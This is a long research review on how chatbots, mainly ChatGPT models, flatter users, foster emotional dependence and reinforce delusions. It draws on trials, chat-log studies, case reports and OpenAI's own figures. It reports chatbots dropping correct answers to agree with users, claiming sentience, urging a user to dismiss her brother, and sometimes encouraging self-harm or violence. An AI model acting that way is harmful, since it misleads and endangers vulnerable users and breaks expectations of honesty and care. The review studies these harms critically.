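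OpenAI's A/B test instead compared an ordinary assistant with a more sycophantic one. Naveed and Fain made a similar comparison with 200 people who discussed policy questions with a chatbot. Participants gave the objective version a mean satisfaction rating of 3.76 out of 5 and the baseline 4.41. Ratings of the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the baseline's, even though the stronger one had abandoned far more correct answers under pressure in the separate test. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small difference. The prompts changed the chatbot's warmth as well as its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked the objective version's manner.

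*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) used a larger sample of 1,500 people, who made decisions such as how to invest and give to charity. When the researchers told an ordinary chatbot to make people feel confident in their initial leaning, participants rated it slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this result was only weakly significant. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need about 16,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that 1.5-point difference. OpenAI had more than enough users, but its own test suggested that they preferred the more sycophantic model.

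These results can all be true. Flattery seems to appeal more in conversations about personal problems than in decisions about money, and people may not want much more of it than ordinary chatbots already provide. The April update also contained other changes, so users may have liked some real improvements along with the flattery, or in spite of it. A more sycophantic model can get better, equal or slightly worse ratings depending on the comparison and the subject, so user approval is a poor way to detect sycophancy.

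Asking users directly about sycophancy might work better. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that when people rated chatbots specifically for sycophancy, they distinguished the highly sycophantic ones from the others, with a very large effect of 2.32 standard deviations. An A/B test could easily ask users whether the chatbot agreed too readily.

But people don't always notice sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that people in political conversations regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) found that novices working on a technical problem were largely unaware of how sycophancy affected a chatbot's answers. One participant rated the less sycophantic chatbot low on reliability because it had contradicted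 the participant's mistaken theory. In a product, a user like that could easily have given a correct answer a thumbs-down.

### Was the fault in the model or in how people used it?

There is a strong case for calling the sycophancy a fault in the model, because it came from training and was visible in the model's outputs. Researchers had also published tests for sycophancy before 2025.

A developer can measure sycophancy even on personal questions that have no agreed answer. Naveed and Fain used 1,591 pairs of stories from an existing benchmark, each pair describing one conflict from opposite sides. A model that tells both people they are not in the wrong may be agreeing with whoever is speaking. GPT-5.4-mini did this in 24.6% of pairs with no special instructions, and in 62.7% when the researchers told it to put agreement first. Sometimes neither person is at fault, so an honest model wouldn't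 necessarily score zero. But a developer could test an old model and its proposed replacement on the same stories and look for an increase, without involving users.

The deployment context may be to blame, because sycophancy can have very different effects. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic but still helped people. It raised more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it, but it also mentioned things the participant might have overlooked. Among people with opposite leanings, choices were 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, it no longer brought people's choices significantly closer together.

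In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. An ordinary model made people less likely to discover the rule and inflated their confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic one. When participants instead received an unbiased selection of examples that followed the rule, they discovered it five times as often. An assistant that mainly supports a person's first guess is especially unhelpful when the person needs to find out that the guess is wrong.

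A sycophancy score alone therefore can't predict how much harm a model will do. The harm also depends on what people use the model for, such as choosing investments or deciding whether to apologise to a sister, and on how many people use it for each. The decline in social satisfaction appeared in an experiment that followed people for three weeks, and no set of test prompts could reproduce such an experiment.

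The harm from the April update is best classified as a deployment-context harm caused by a tendency that OpenAI could have measured before release. The company would have struggled to estimate how many people the update would hurt, but a clear rise in sycophancy over the previous version would have been reason enough to stop the launch, since OpenAI's own rules discouraged it.

### How newer models score

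OpenAI says that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, also describes outside tests. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

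A two-thirds reduction could still leave a lot of sycophancy, and other measurements suggest that it is still common. Naveed and Fain asked GPT-5.4-mini questions with two possible answers after a simulated user had expressed a view. A neutral model would agree with the user about half the time, but the baseline version agreed in 72% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of questions. In 94.7% of the comparisons that showed a difference, it gave more positive feedback on a piece of work when the user said that they really liked it. That share was slightly higher than for the two versions instructed to be sycophantic, even though the strongly sycophantic version gave up far more correct answers under pressure. A single score in a system card could easily hide such differences. These figures may not apply to what most customers use, because GPT-5.4-mini is a smaller model and the researchers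 tested it outside ChatGPT.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models from eight companies with the opening messages from their experiment. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance showed no significant trend among models released since 2024. Their participants rated GPT-5.2 as more useful than GPT-4o, by 0.18 points on the five-point scale, but rated the deliberately more sycophantic chatbots as slightly less useful. At least for decisions like these, a company can make a model more popular without making it flatter people more.

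## How does using a chatbot turn into emotional dependence?

Emotional dependence on a chatbot takes many conversations to develop, whereas flattery can appear in a single reply. Dependence is an attachment that harms a person's relationships or well-being or interferes with their duties, so someone can use a chatbot heavily, or feel real affection for it, without being dependent. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) count reliance as overreliance when it becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or leaves someone less able to make their own decisions.

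### How a habit can form

Suppose a man has just moved to a new city and asks ChatGPT to help him write to his landlord. He mentions that he doesn't know anyone there and gets a kind reply. A few nights later he can't sleep and it is too late to ring his sister, so he tells the chatbot about his day. Its reply includes a question about how things turned out with the landlord. After a month he talks to it every evening. When his sister rings, he keeps the call short because he has already talked through his day.

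The replies are kind because training made the model warm and attentive. The memory and all-night service are product features, and OpenAI could restrict either without retraining the model. The man's empty evenings and his reluctance to wake his sister also contribute. Someone who shares a flat with three friends might use the same chatbot for a year and discuss only practical matters, such as a problem with the landlord.

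Many people seem to start using chatbots for emotional support by accident. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of a Reddit forum on AI companionship, whose members had mostly stumbled on emotional support while using general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues also asked 1,894 people what they expected from sharing an emotional experience with a human or a chatbot. On average, participants expected a human to be more supportive (by 0.43 standard deviations) but also more judgemental (by 0.71).

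A short conversation can change whether people say they would rather talk to a chatbot or a person. In two experiments, participants said which they would prefer for discussing a recent emotional experience, and the researchers then assigned them a partner at random. Among the 944 people in the analysis, 70.1% of those who talked to a chatbot for five minutes said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person for the same time. The effect also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human. But the human partner was a stranger, not a friend or a therapist, and participants answered right after the conversation, so the change may not have lasted.

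People generally rated the chatbot's support above the human's only if they had asked for a chatbot. An automated analysis found the chatbot's replies equally empathetic whether or not people had asked for it. Users' expectations therefore affected their experience even when the quality of the replies did not change.

### The four-week trial

Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed people for longer. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 adults in the United States who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team recruited 2,539 people and paid $100 to those who finished. More than 60% did not finish.

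The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of ChatGPT and one of three types of topic, making nine groups of about 109 people each. One version offered only text, another had a neutral, professional voice, and the third had a voice with a more engaging personality. People with a voice version could still type, because the researchers couldn't switch text off. Some participants received a personal prompt each day, such as a request for help reflecting on a treasured memory. Others received a practical one, such as a prompt about budgeting, and the rest could talk about anything.

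Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, social contact with other people from 0 to 5, and both emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it from 1 to 5. The researchers measured loneliness and social contact before the trial began, but first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, so any dependence that formed in that week counted as part of the starting level.

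Fang and colleagues found that the randomly assigned versions and topics had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. This result doesn't support the idea that a more engaging voice makes people more dependent, but the trial could have missed a small effect. A simple comparison between two versions, with about 327 people each, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. The fall in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found with a sycophantic chatbot was smaller, at 0.20.

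Whichever group they were in, the people who used ChatGPT most finished the trial lonelier, with less social contact, and with more dependence and problematic use. But the researchers didn't assign the extra time, so this is a correlation. For social contact it was fairly weak. Phang and colleagues report −0.217 between time spent and the change over the month, which means time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. People who had less social contact at the start also tended to use ChatGPT slightly more, and something like a break-up could both isolate a person and give them more to talk about.

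Participants who trusted the chatbot more, or saw it as a friend, also tended to be more dependent. The researchers asked about these feelings only at the end of the study, so the feelings could equally have been a result of the dependence or a cause of it. People who had used companion chatbots before also tended to be more dependent, so some may have had the habit before the study began.

On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the four weeks but had less contact with other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't establish whether ChatGPT caused either change. The time of year might explain both.

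Some early accounts of the trial reported more definite effects. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) linked voice to better well-being after brief use and worse outcomes after prolonged daily use. It also linked non-personal conversations to greater dependence. In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues compared the groups after adjusting for time spent. This adjustment could mislead, because people spent longer with the voice versions. Suppose a typical person spends ten minutes with a voice version and five with text. Comparing only people who spent ten minutes sets typical voice users against unusually heavy text users, who might be more prone to dependence with any version. Text would then look worse even if it had done no harm. The revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

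### Choosing a chatbot over a person

A later analysis of the same trial did find an effect of the assigned topic, though on a different outcome. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human. Shi and colleagues report these changes:

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
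|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After adjusting for people's first answers, Shi and colleagues found that the odds of choosing an AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. In the open-ended group, whose conversations were closest to everyday use, the odds were 2.25 times as high as in the non-personal group. Only the personal group had a significantly larger fall in willingness to choose a human than the non-personal group.

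Before the trial began, 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen an AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. That gap is larger than random assignment usually produces in groups of this size. Uneven dropout is one possible reason. The adjustment accounts for the difference in first answers, but not for other ways the people who stayed might have differed.

People can become more willing to confide in a chatbot without becoming dependent on it, and this could help someone who has nobody else to ask. At the end, most participants still said they would choose a human, and they reported only what they would do, not whom they actually turned to. The sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment also did not reduce the time people spent with others. The evidence that people warm to a chatbot is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this makes them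 withdraw from other people.

### Emotional use in ordinary ChatGPT traffic

A trial that pays people to talk to ChatGPT every day can't show how many would do so anyway. OpenAI, which had warned about emotional reliance in 2024, therefore also analysed ordinary use of the product. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without anyone at the company reading them. Each classifier used a language model to answer a question about a conversation, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether the chatbot had used a pet name like "sweetie".

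The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud in real time. It compared a random sample of voice users with heavy users, defined as anyone among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. It therefore left out people who formed an attachment mainly by typing.

Even among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English, most rarely or never triggered a typical classifier for signs of emotional use. These signs appeared regularly only among the most emotional tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would have hidden this pattern. In a survey with 4,076 responses, heavy users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. People chose whether to respond, so users who felt friendliest toward ChatGPT may be over- or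 underrepresented.

Phang and colleagues also tracked the heavy users over three months. Among those active on at least 14 days, signs of emotional use mostly stayed level or became less common, and rose for only a small group. So the steady escalation in the story of the man and his sister is not the usual pattern. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot had encouraged the rise in that small group or something had changed in those people's lives.

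In ordinary use, most signs of emotion were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, where people couldn't choose their version, text users showed more of them. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice, so a company that looked only at its traffic might wrongly conclude that voice caused the emotion.

Estimates of prevalence also depend heavily on what researchers count. Shi and colleagues cite estimates that around 25% of people report using AI for emotional support, and that roughly 3% of conversations on general-purpose chatbots involve it. Both could be right, because someone who asks for comfort once a month may also ask hundreds of questions about work. Neither figure measures dependence. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment.

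### Companion apps

Replika and Character.AI are built for sustained relationships with a chatbot character, so their users are a different population. Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users, after removing those that were only role play. They looked for signs of overreliance, such as repeated requests for comfort or a loss of confidence in one's own judgement, and separately for evidence of harm, such as damage to the person's other relationships.

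At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the chat histories, but evidence of harm appeared in only 10.5% (12 histories). Only 9.8% of users' messages contained a sign. No single sign reliably accompanied harm. The way signs combined with each other and with the person's circumstances, such as a lack of other support, mattered more.

These percentages can't be generalized to all users of companion apps, because the participants volunteered to share private conversations and longer histories have more chances to contain at least one sign. Among the 63 people in the wider sample whose data included usable dates, the median history covered only 0.1 days, or about 2.4 hours, so the study is better at describing what overreliance looks like than how it grows. Harm can also happen outside the conversations, where the transcripts don't record it.

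People who struggle with chatbots describe a longer process. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one for people who feel addicted to chatbots. The most common theme was difficulty with self-control, which included posts about relapse and attempts to cut down. One isolated person had depended on AI for about a year when a disturbing reply filled them with guilt and made them want to stop. A forum about addiction attracts people with a problem, so the posts can't be used to estimate how common these experiences are.

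Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which other users credited their chatbot companions with making them less lonely and easing suicidal thoughts. A late-night conversation with a chatbot could help someone who has no one to call, even though the same conversation may be harmful when it replaces a call to a sister.

### When a company changes or removes the model

An attached user can also suffer when the chatbot changes or disappears. This can happen even to someone who never neglected a friend or a duty and whose use was manageable until then.

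In February 2023, the company behind Replika stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic role play, and many users complained that their companions had become cold or seemed like strangers. Users reacted similarly in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers, but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

When Soulmate, another companion app, closed, users described losing a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. These accounts can't show how many users felt the same way. One post that Zhu and colleagues analysed also described distress after a platform changed, following a long period of emotional dependence.

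OpenAI had some evidence of this risk nine months before it removed GPT-4o. In the November 2024 survey, both heavy users and the comparison group appeared sensitive to changes in the model, such as its voice or personality, and Phang and colleagues found slightly more distress about change among the heavy users. The survey covered only people who used voice mode and answered a pop-up on the website, so OpenAI could not use it to predict how all ChatGPT users would react.

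Attachment also makes a common safety measure, withdrawing or replacing a model, more likely to hurt users. The longer a company waits to correct a problem, the more people the correction may hurt. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update in April 2025, people had used it for only a few days. GPT-4o itself had been available for more than a year by that August, long enough for some users to build a daily routine around it. Even a replacement that is safer for most people, as researchers found GPT-5.2 to be, can distress someone who was attached to the old model.

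### What a test of single replies would show

Before release, a tester could have written a message from a lonely user, collected the model's reply and scored it for warmth, flattery or any suggestion of talking to other people. Such scores can reveal differences between versions of a chatbot. In the first version of the trial paper, Fang and colleagues report that an average of 47% of the text chatbot's messages were empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. The engaging voice ignored signs that the user was uncomfortable or needed space in 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for the text version.

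A developer might have good reasons to correct some of this behaviour, but ranking the versions by warmth would not have identified a more dangerous one, because they did not produce significantly different levels of dependence. Time spent with the chatbot was a better guide to who did badly. A single reply doesn't show how much time the user has spent, how lonely they are, what other relationships they have or why they chose a chatbot. Phang and colleagues similarly argue that harm from repeated use may not occur within one conversation and may not be visible from the model alone.

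Testing single replies would also have missed the distress users felt when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. A tester could compare GPT-4o with GPT-5 and find that one was warmer, but a user's reaction to the change depends on what they have come to expect from the old model over months of use.

A reply that is harmless by itself can also be harmful as part of a pattern. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of supportive replies that, when repeated, reinforce someone's withdrawal from other people. "I'm here whenever you want to talk" is reasonable to tell a man who can't sleep on his third night in a new city. To judge the same reply two months later, a tester would need to know that he has read it every night since and no longer answers his sister's calls.

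## How do chatbots reinforce delusions, and how much harm results?

Talking to a chatbot every night for months can change what a person believes as well as whom they talk to. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that someone keeps even when the evidence contradicts it. Delusions often occur in psychosis, a broader condition that can also include hallucinations and disordered thinking, and sometimes in mania, a period of abnormally high energy and little sleep. News reports call cases involving chatbots "AI psychosis", but *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that this is not an established diagnosis.

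### How the loop works

Suppose a woman who has barely slept for a week sees a street lamp go out as she walks under it. She tells a chatbot that the lamps are reacting to her. It replies that other people have noticed the same thing, suggests that she may be unusually sensitive to electric fields, and offers to help her keep a record. The next night she reports three more lamps, and the chatbot calls this a pattern and speculates about what else her "field" could affect. Her brother tells her that worn-out lamps often switch off and on by themselves. When she repeats this to the chatbot, it answers that families often doubt relatives who have unusual gifts. After that she stops talking to her brother about the lamps.

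The woman starts with a suspicion, and the chatbot gives her an explanation, a project and a reason to ignore her brother. Her record is also misleading, because she writes down the lamps that go out but not the hundreds that stay lit. By the third night, she has more to tell the chatbot and has stopped listening to her brother, who might have talked her out of it.

The chatbot's earlier replies also affect its later ones. Each time she writes, the model's prompt includes the conversation so far, including its own remark about electric fields. A reply that continues the story fits that text more naturally than one that abandons it. If the product's memory stores a note that she is sensitive to electric fields, the idea can return in a new conversation. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes a similar process, in which a model relies increasingly on its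 own earlier inferences and less on the user's latest message, but the paper offers no data.

A user can also easily mistake a chatbot's agreement for evidence. Suppose the woman initially sees a 10% chance that the lamps react to her, and assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with her if she is right as if she is wrong. Each agreeing reply then doubles the odds, so five replies raise them from 1:9 to 32:9, a probability of 78%. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its replies are not evidence and she should still be at 10%. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to argue that even someone who weighs evidence perfectly can become confident in a false belief. So the loop doesn't require an irrational user, although a formal model can't show how often it happens to real users.

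### What people's chat logs contain

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 behaviours, had a language model label every message for them, and checked a sample by hand. The model's labels matched the human majority's 77.9% of the time.

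Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots described themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. They sometimes dismissed evidence against a belief, as in the example of the lamps. One user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another, which had much the same effect as stored memory.

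Some replies were more immediately dangerous. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4% of these cases. In 9.9%, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two different figures, 17% and 33.3%, for how often they encouraged it.

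These percentages describe severe cases. Many participants came from a support group, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't measure how often the same chatbots flatter people who stay well.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same project to ask who was influencing whom. Their statistical model estimates the chance $p$ that the next message will endorse a delusion:

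$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \sum_m \beta_m z_m.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a baseline, and each $z_m$ adds up the fading effects of earlier delusional messages along one pathway, such as from the user to the chatbot. The coefficient $\beta_m$ is the strength of that pathway. There are four pathways because the user and the chatbot can each influence the other's later messages and their own.

A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply ($\beta = 5.68$), but that effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages was weaker at first ($\beta = 1.25$) but took 2.5 turns to halve, so it could build up. If every message endorses a delusion, the chatbot's accumulated influence on itself grows to about four times the effect of its latest message alone, while the user's influence on the chatbot grows to only about 1.3 times the effect of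 the user's latest message. Over the whole dataset, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four influences and roughly tripled the odds of another delusional reply. Each of the other three raised the odds by about 30% to 50%.

The chatbot's messages also helped to predict the user's, and a statistical model that left out this link fitted the logs much worse. But as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the chatbot influenced the user. If the woman with the lamps sleeps less each night, her messages might get stranger whatever the chatbot writes, and researchers with no record of her sleep could wrongly blame the chatbot.

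### Case reports and patient records

Doctors can provide information missing from chat logs, such as a diagnosis and a patient's history. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Excerpts from his conversations appeared to show a chatbot supporting his delusions and contradicting medical advice. He was diagnosed with a drug-induced episode, so the chatbot's likely role was to make it worse or harder to treat.

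*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. After six weeks on an antipsychotic drug, he had improved only a little and had started to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have kept the delusion going, but people with psychosis often withdraw from others, so the evenings alone could also have been a symptom. Case reports like this one establish that something can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, because doctors tend to publish unusual cases.

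Two groups have searched the records of a whole health service. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish study led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist who suggested in 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions. His group searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. The words appeared in the notes of 126 patients, and two assessors judged that chatbot use had possibly harmed 38 of them. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients. The notes also described 32 patients whose chatbot use might have helped them, for example by providing company or helping them understand their symptoms.

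Staff hadn't systematically asked patients about chatbots, so the search could find only what someone had happened to write down. Østergaard thinks there are many more cases than the 38 it found. He also thinks such notes became more common partly because staff grew more aware of the problem.

The second study covered 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of these cases and was the subject of the delusion in 21%. It had rarely triggered new symptoms. Of the 28 patients, 61% were having their first episode of psychosis.

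Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers point to that model's sycophancy. The timing is weak evidence against GPT-4o in particular, because more than half of the study period fell after the release, and both chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were growing. In an earlier preprint of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the search word "ChatGPT" found only 53.6% of the 28 patients. According to the preprint, three raters sorted patients by reading their notes. Nobody has clinically validated the rating system, according to Psychiatric News.

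### Tests with simulated and replayed conversations

Researchers can simulate users to test many models without putting anyone at risk. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) contains 16 scripted cases, each with 12 turns in four phases, in which a character moves towards a delusion and a possible harm such as financial ruin. *AI Psychosis* (2026) instead built simulated users from people's Reddit posts and had them talk to GPT-5 and two other models. Simulated users let researchers follow a whole conversation, but they also reflect the researchers' assumptions about how people react, so a real person might not become more deluded when a simulated one does.

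Simpler tests use one message at a time. The Washington Times (2026) describes a study in which psychiatrists gave ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make, and 79 ordinary ones for comparison. The study, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (JAMA Network), found that all three versions tested often replied inappropriately to the psychotic statements, though GPT-5 did better than the free product. Single-message tests can reveal a bad first reply, such as the one about electric fields, but not the build-up that Mehta and colleagues found.

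Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, took 589 excerpts from the real chat logs of 18 people in the earlier project. After each user message, they gave the model being tested the original conversation so far and had a second model judge its reply. They measured four behaviours related to delusion, including endorsing a delusion and claiming to be sentient. GPT-4o showed them in 50.3% of its replies on average, and GPT-5.4 in 15.6%. Progress was uneven, since the older GPT-4 Turbo had scored 32.3%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%.

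Harmful behaviour became more common in longer conversations, which a developer that tested only short ones would have missed. Adding 100 earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for how much of the same behaviour those messages contained. With 350 extra messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

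The replay cannot show how the user would have responded to the new model's replies, because each test returns to the original transcript. If GPT-5.4 had told the woman that old lamps often fail, the reply would count in its favor even though she might not have believed it.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania?

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of all its weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The post also gave estimates for suicide and emotional reliance. In each category, it compared an updated version of GPT-5 with the August version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, scoring each version by the share of its replies that complied with OpenAI's own guidelines.

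| Category | Weekly users | Messages | August GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

The Decoder calculated in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* that 0.07% of about 800 million weekly users would be 560,000 people. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

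OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. As an invented example, suppose that 200 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier finds 160 of them but also wrongly flags 540 of the other 999,800, an error rate of only 0.054%. It flags 700 people in total, or 0.07%, when the true figure is 0.02%. Among 800 million users, the estimate would be 560,000 people when the true number is 160,000. A classifier that missed most real cases and made few false alarms would produce an estimate that is too low. OpenAI's post doesn't give error rates, so we can't correct the estimate.

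The figure also doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. It would include a man with a long-standing illness who mentions his symptoms and gets a sensible reply. It might miss the woman with the lamps in her first week, when she seems excited but shows no sign of an emergency.

### Why hard test cases exaggerate

OpenAI built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The August score of 27% therefore does not mean that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of ordinary conversations about psychosis or mania. If a chatbot replies well in 990 of 1,000 such conversations and a tester keeps only the ten failures, the chatbot will score close to zero on the test, even though it is right 99% of the time in use.

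Selecting failures also tends to exaggerate improvement, because a model's replies vary and it won't repeat every mistake. In the original *DelusionEval* excerpts, most of which came from GPT-4o, 86.2% of replies showed delusion-related behaviour on average. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, the rate was 50.3%. The comparison isn't exact, because about 10% of the originals came from other models and another 26% from unknown ones, which may include GPT-4o. But the researchers expected a large fall because they had chosen harmful conversations.

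OpenAI's own figures also vary with how they were measured. On the difficult psychosis and mania conversations, the share of non-compliant replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of almost 90%. OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in real traffic. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% fewer undesirable replies. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so scores depend partly on who is judging.

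Hard cases are still useful to a developer because an ordinary sample contains very few conversations of this kind. But OpenAI ran the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance on the August model only after its launch, so it had no such scores to consider when it decided to release that version. It has since promised to include both subjects in its standard tests for new models.

### Do chatbots cause the delusions?

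This evidence has three possible explanations. Chatbots may cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well, they may worsen an illness that has already begun, or they may just happen to be used by people who would have become equally ill without them. Different explanations could be true of different people.

The claim that chatbots cause delusions has the least clinical support. A *Lancet Psychiatry* review of 20 media accounts, reported in Mint's *The dangers of sycophantic AI*, found it unclear whether chatbots could produce psychosis in someone with no existing vulnerability. Seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 include allegations of delusions, dependency and suicide. The courts have to test these claims and may also have to decide whether the company could have foreseen such use.

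The Vanderbilt ratings fit the second reading better, since the chatbot had usually amplified existing symptoms. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, thinks people in early psychosis are especially vulnerable because they badly want to understand what is happening to them, and a chatbot will always give them an answer. But causing an illness is not sharply distinct from worsening one. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* quotes a psychiatrist who says psychosis often starts when something such as a strong drug or a break-up affects a person with an underlying vulnerability. If the woman with the lamps had such a vulnerability and would have recovered after a good night's sleep, we could reasonably say the chatbot caused her delusion.

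Some cases may also be coincidence. Technology has long appeared in delusions, and psychiatrists were writing about patients tormented by an imaginary "influencing machine" in 1919. Vanderbilt found another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that poor sleep and withdrawal from other people can come before a crisis, so all-night conversations could be an early sign of illness rather than a cause. Even a reply that plainly endorses a delusion may not have changed the outcome, because contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, as Mehta and colleagues note.

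It seems most likely that chatbots made some patients' symptoms worse. Chatbots have repeatedly supported false beliefs, and clinicians in two countries have independently linked this to worsening symptoms. None of the studies can show how those patients would have done without a chatbot.

The most direct test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that encourages delusions or to one that doesn't, but Mehta and colleagues rightly call this unethical. A company that has to introduce a safer version gradually anyway could instead give it first to a random half of the users who agree to take part, and follow both halves through their medical records. Episodes of psychosis are rare, so the study would have to be very large.

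The three readings predict different results. If chatbots cause psychosis, fewer people should develop it in the half with the safer version. If chatbots only worsen it, about as many people should develop it in each half, but those with the safer version should have milder or shorter episodes. If chatbots make no difference, both halves should have similar numbers of cases and similar severity, but that result could also mean the safer version wasn't different enough to help.

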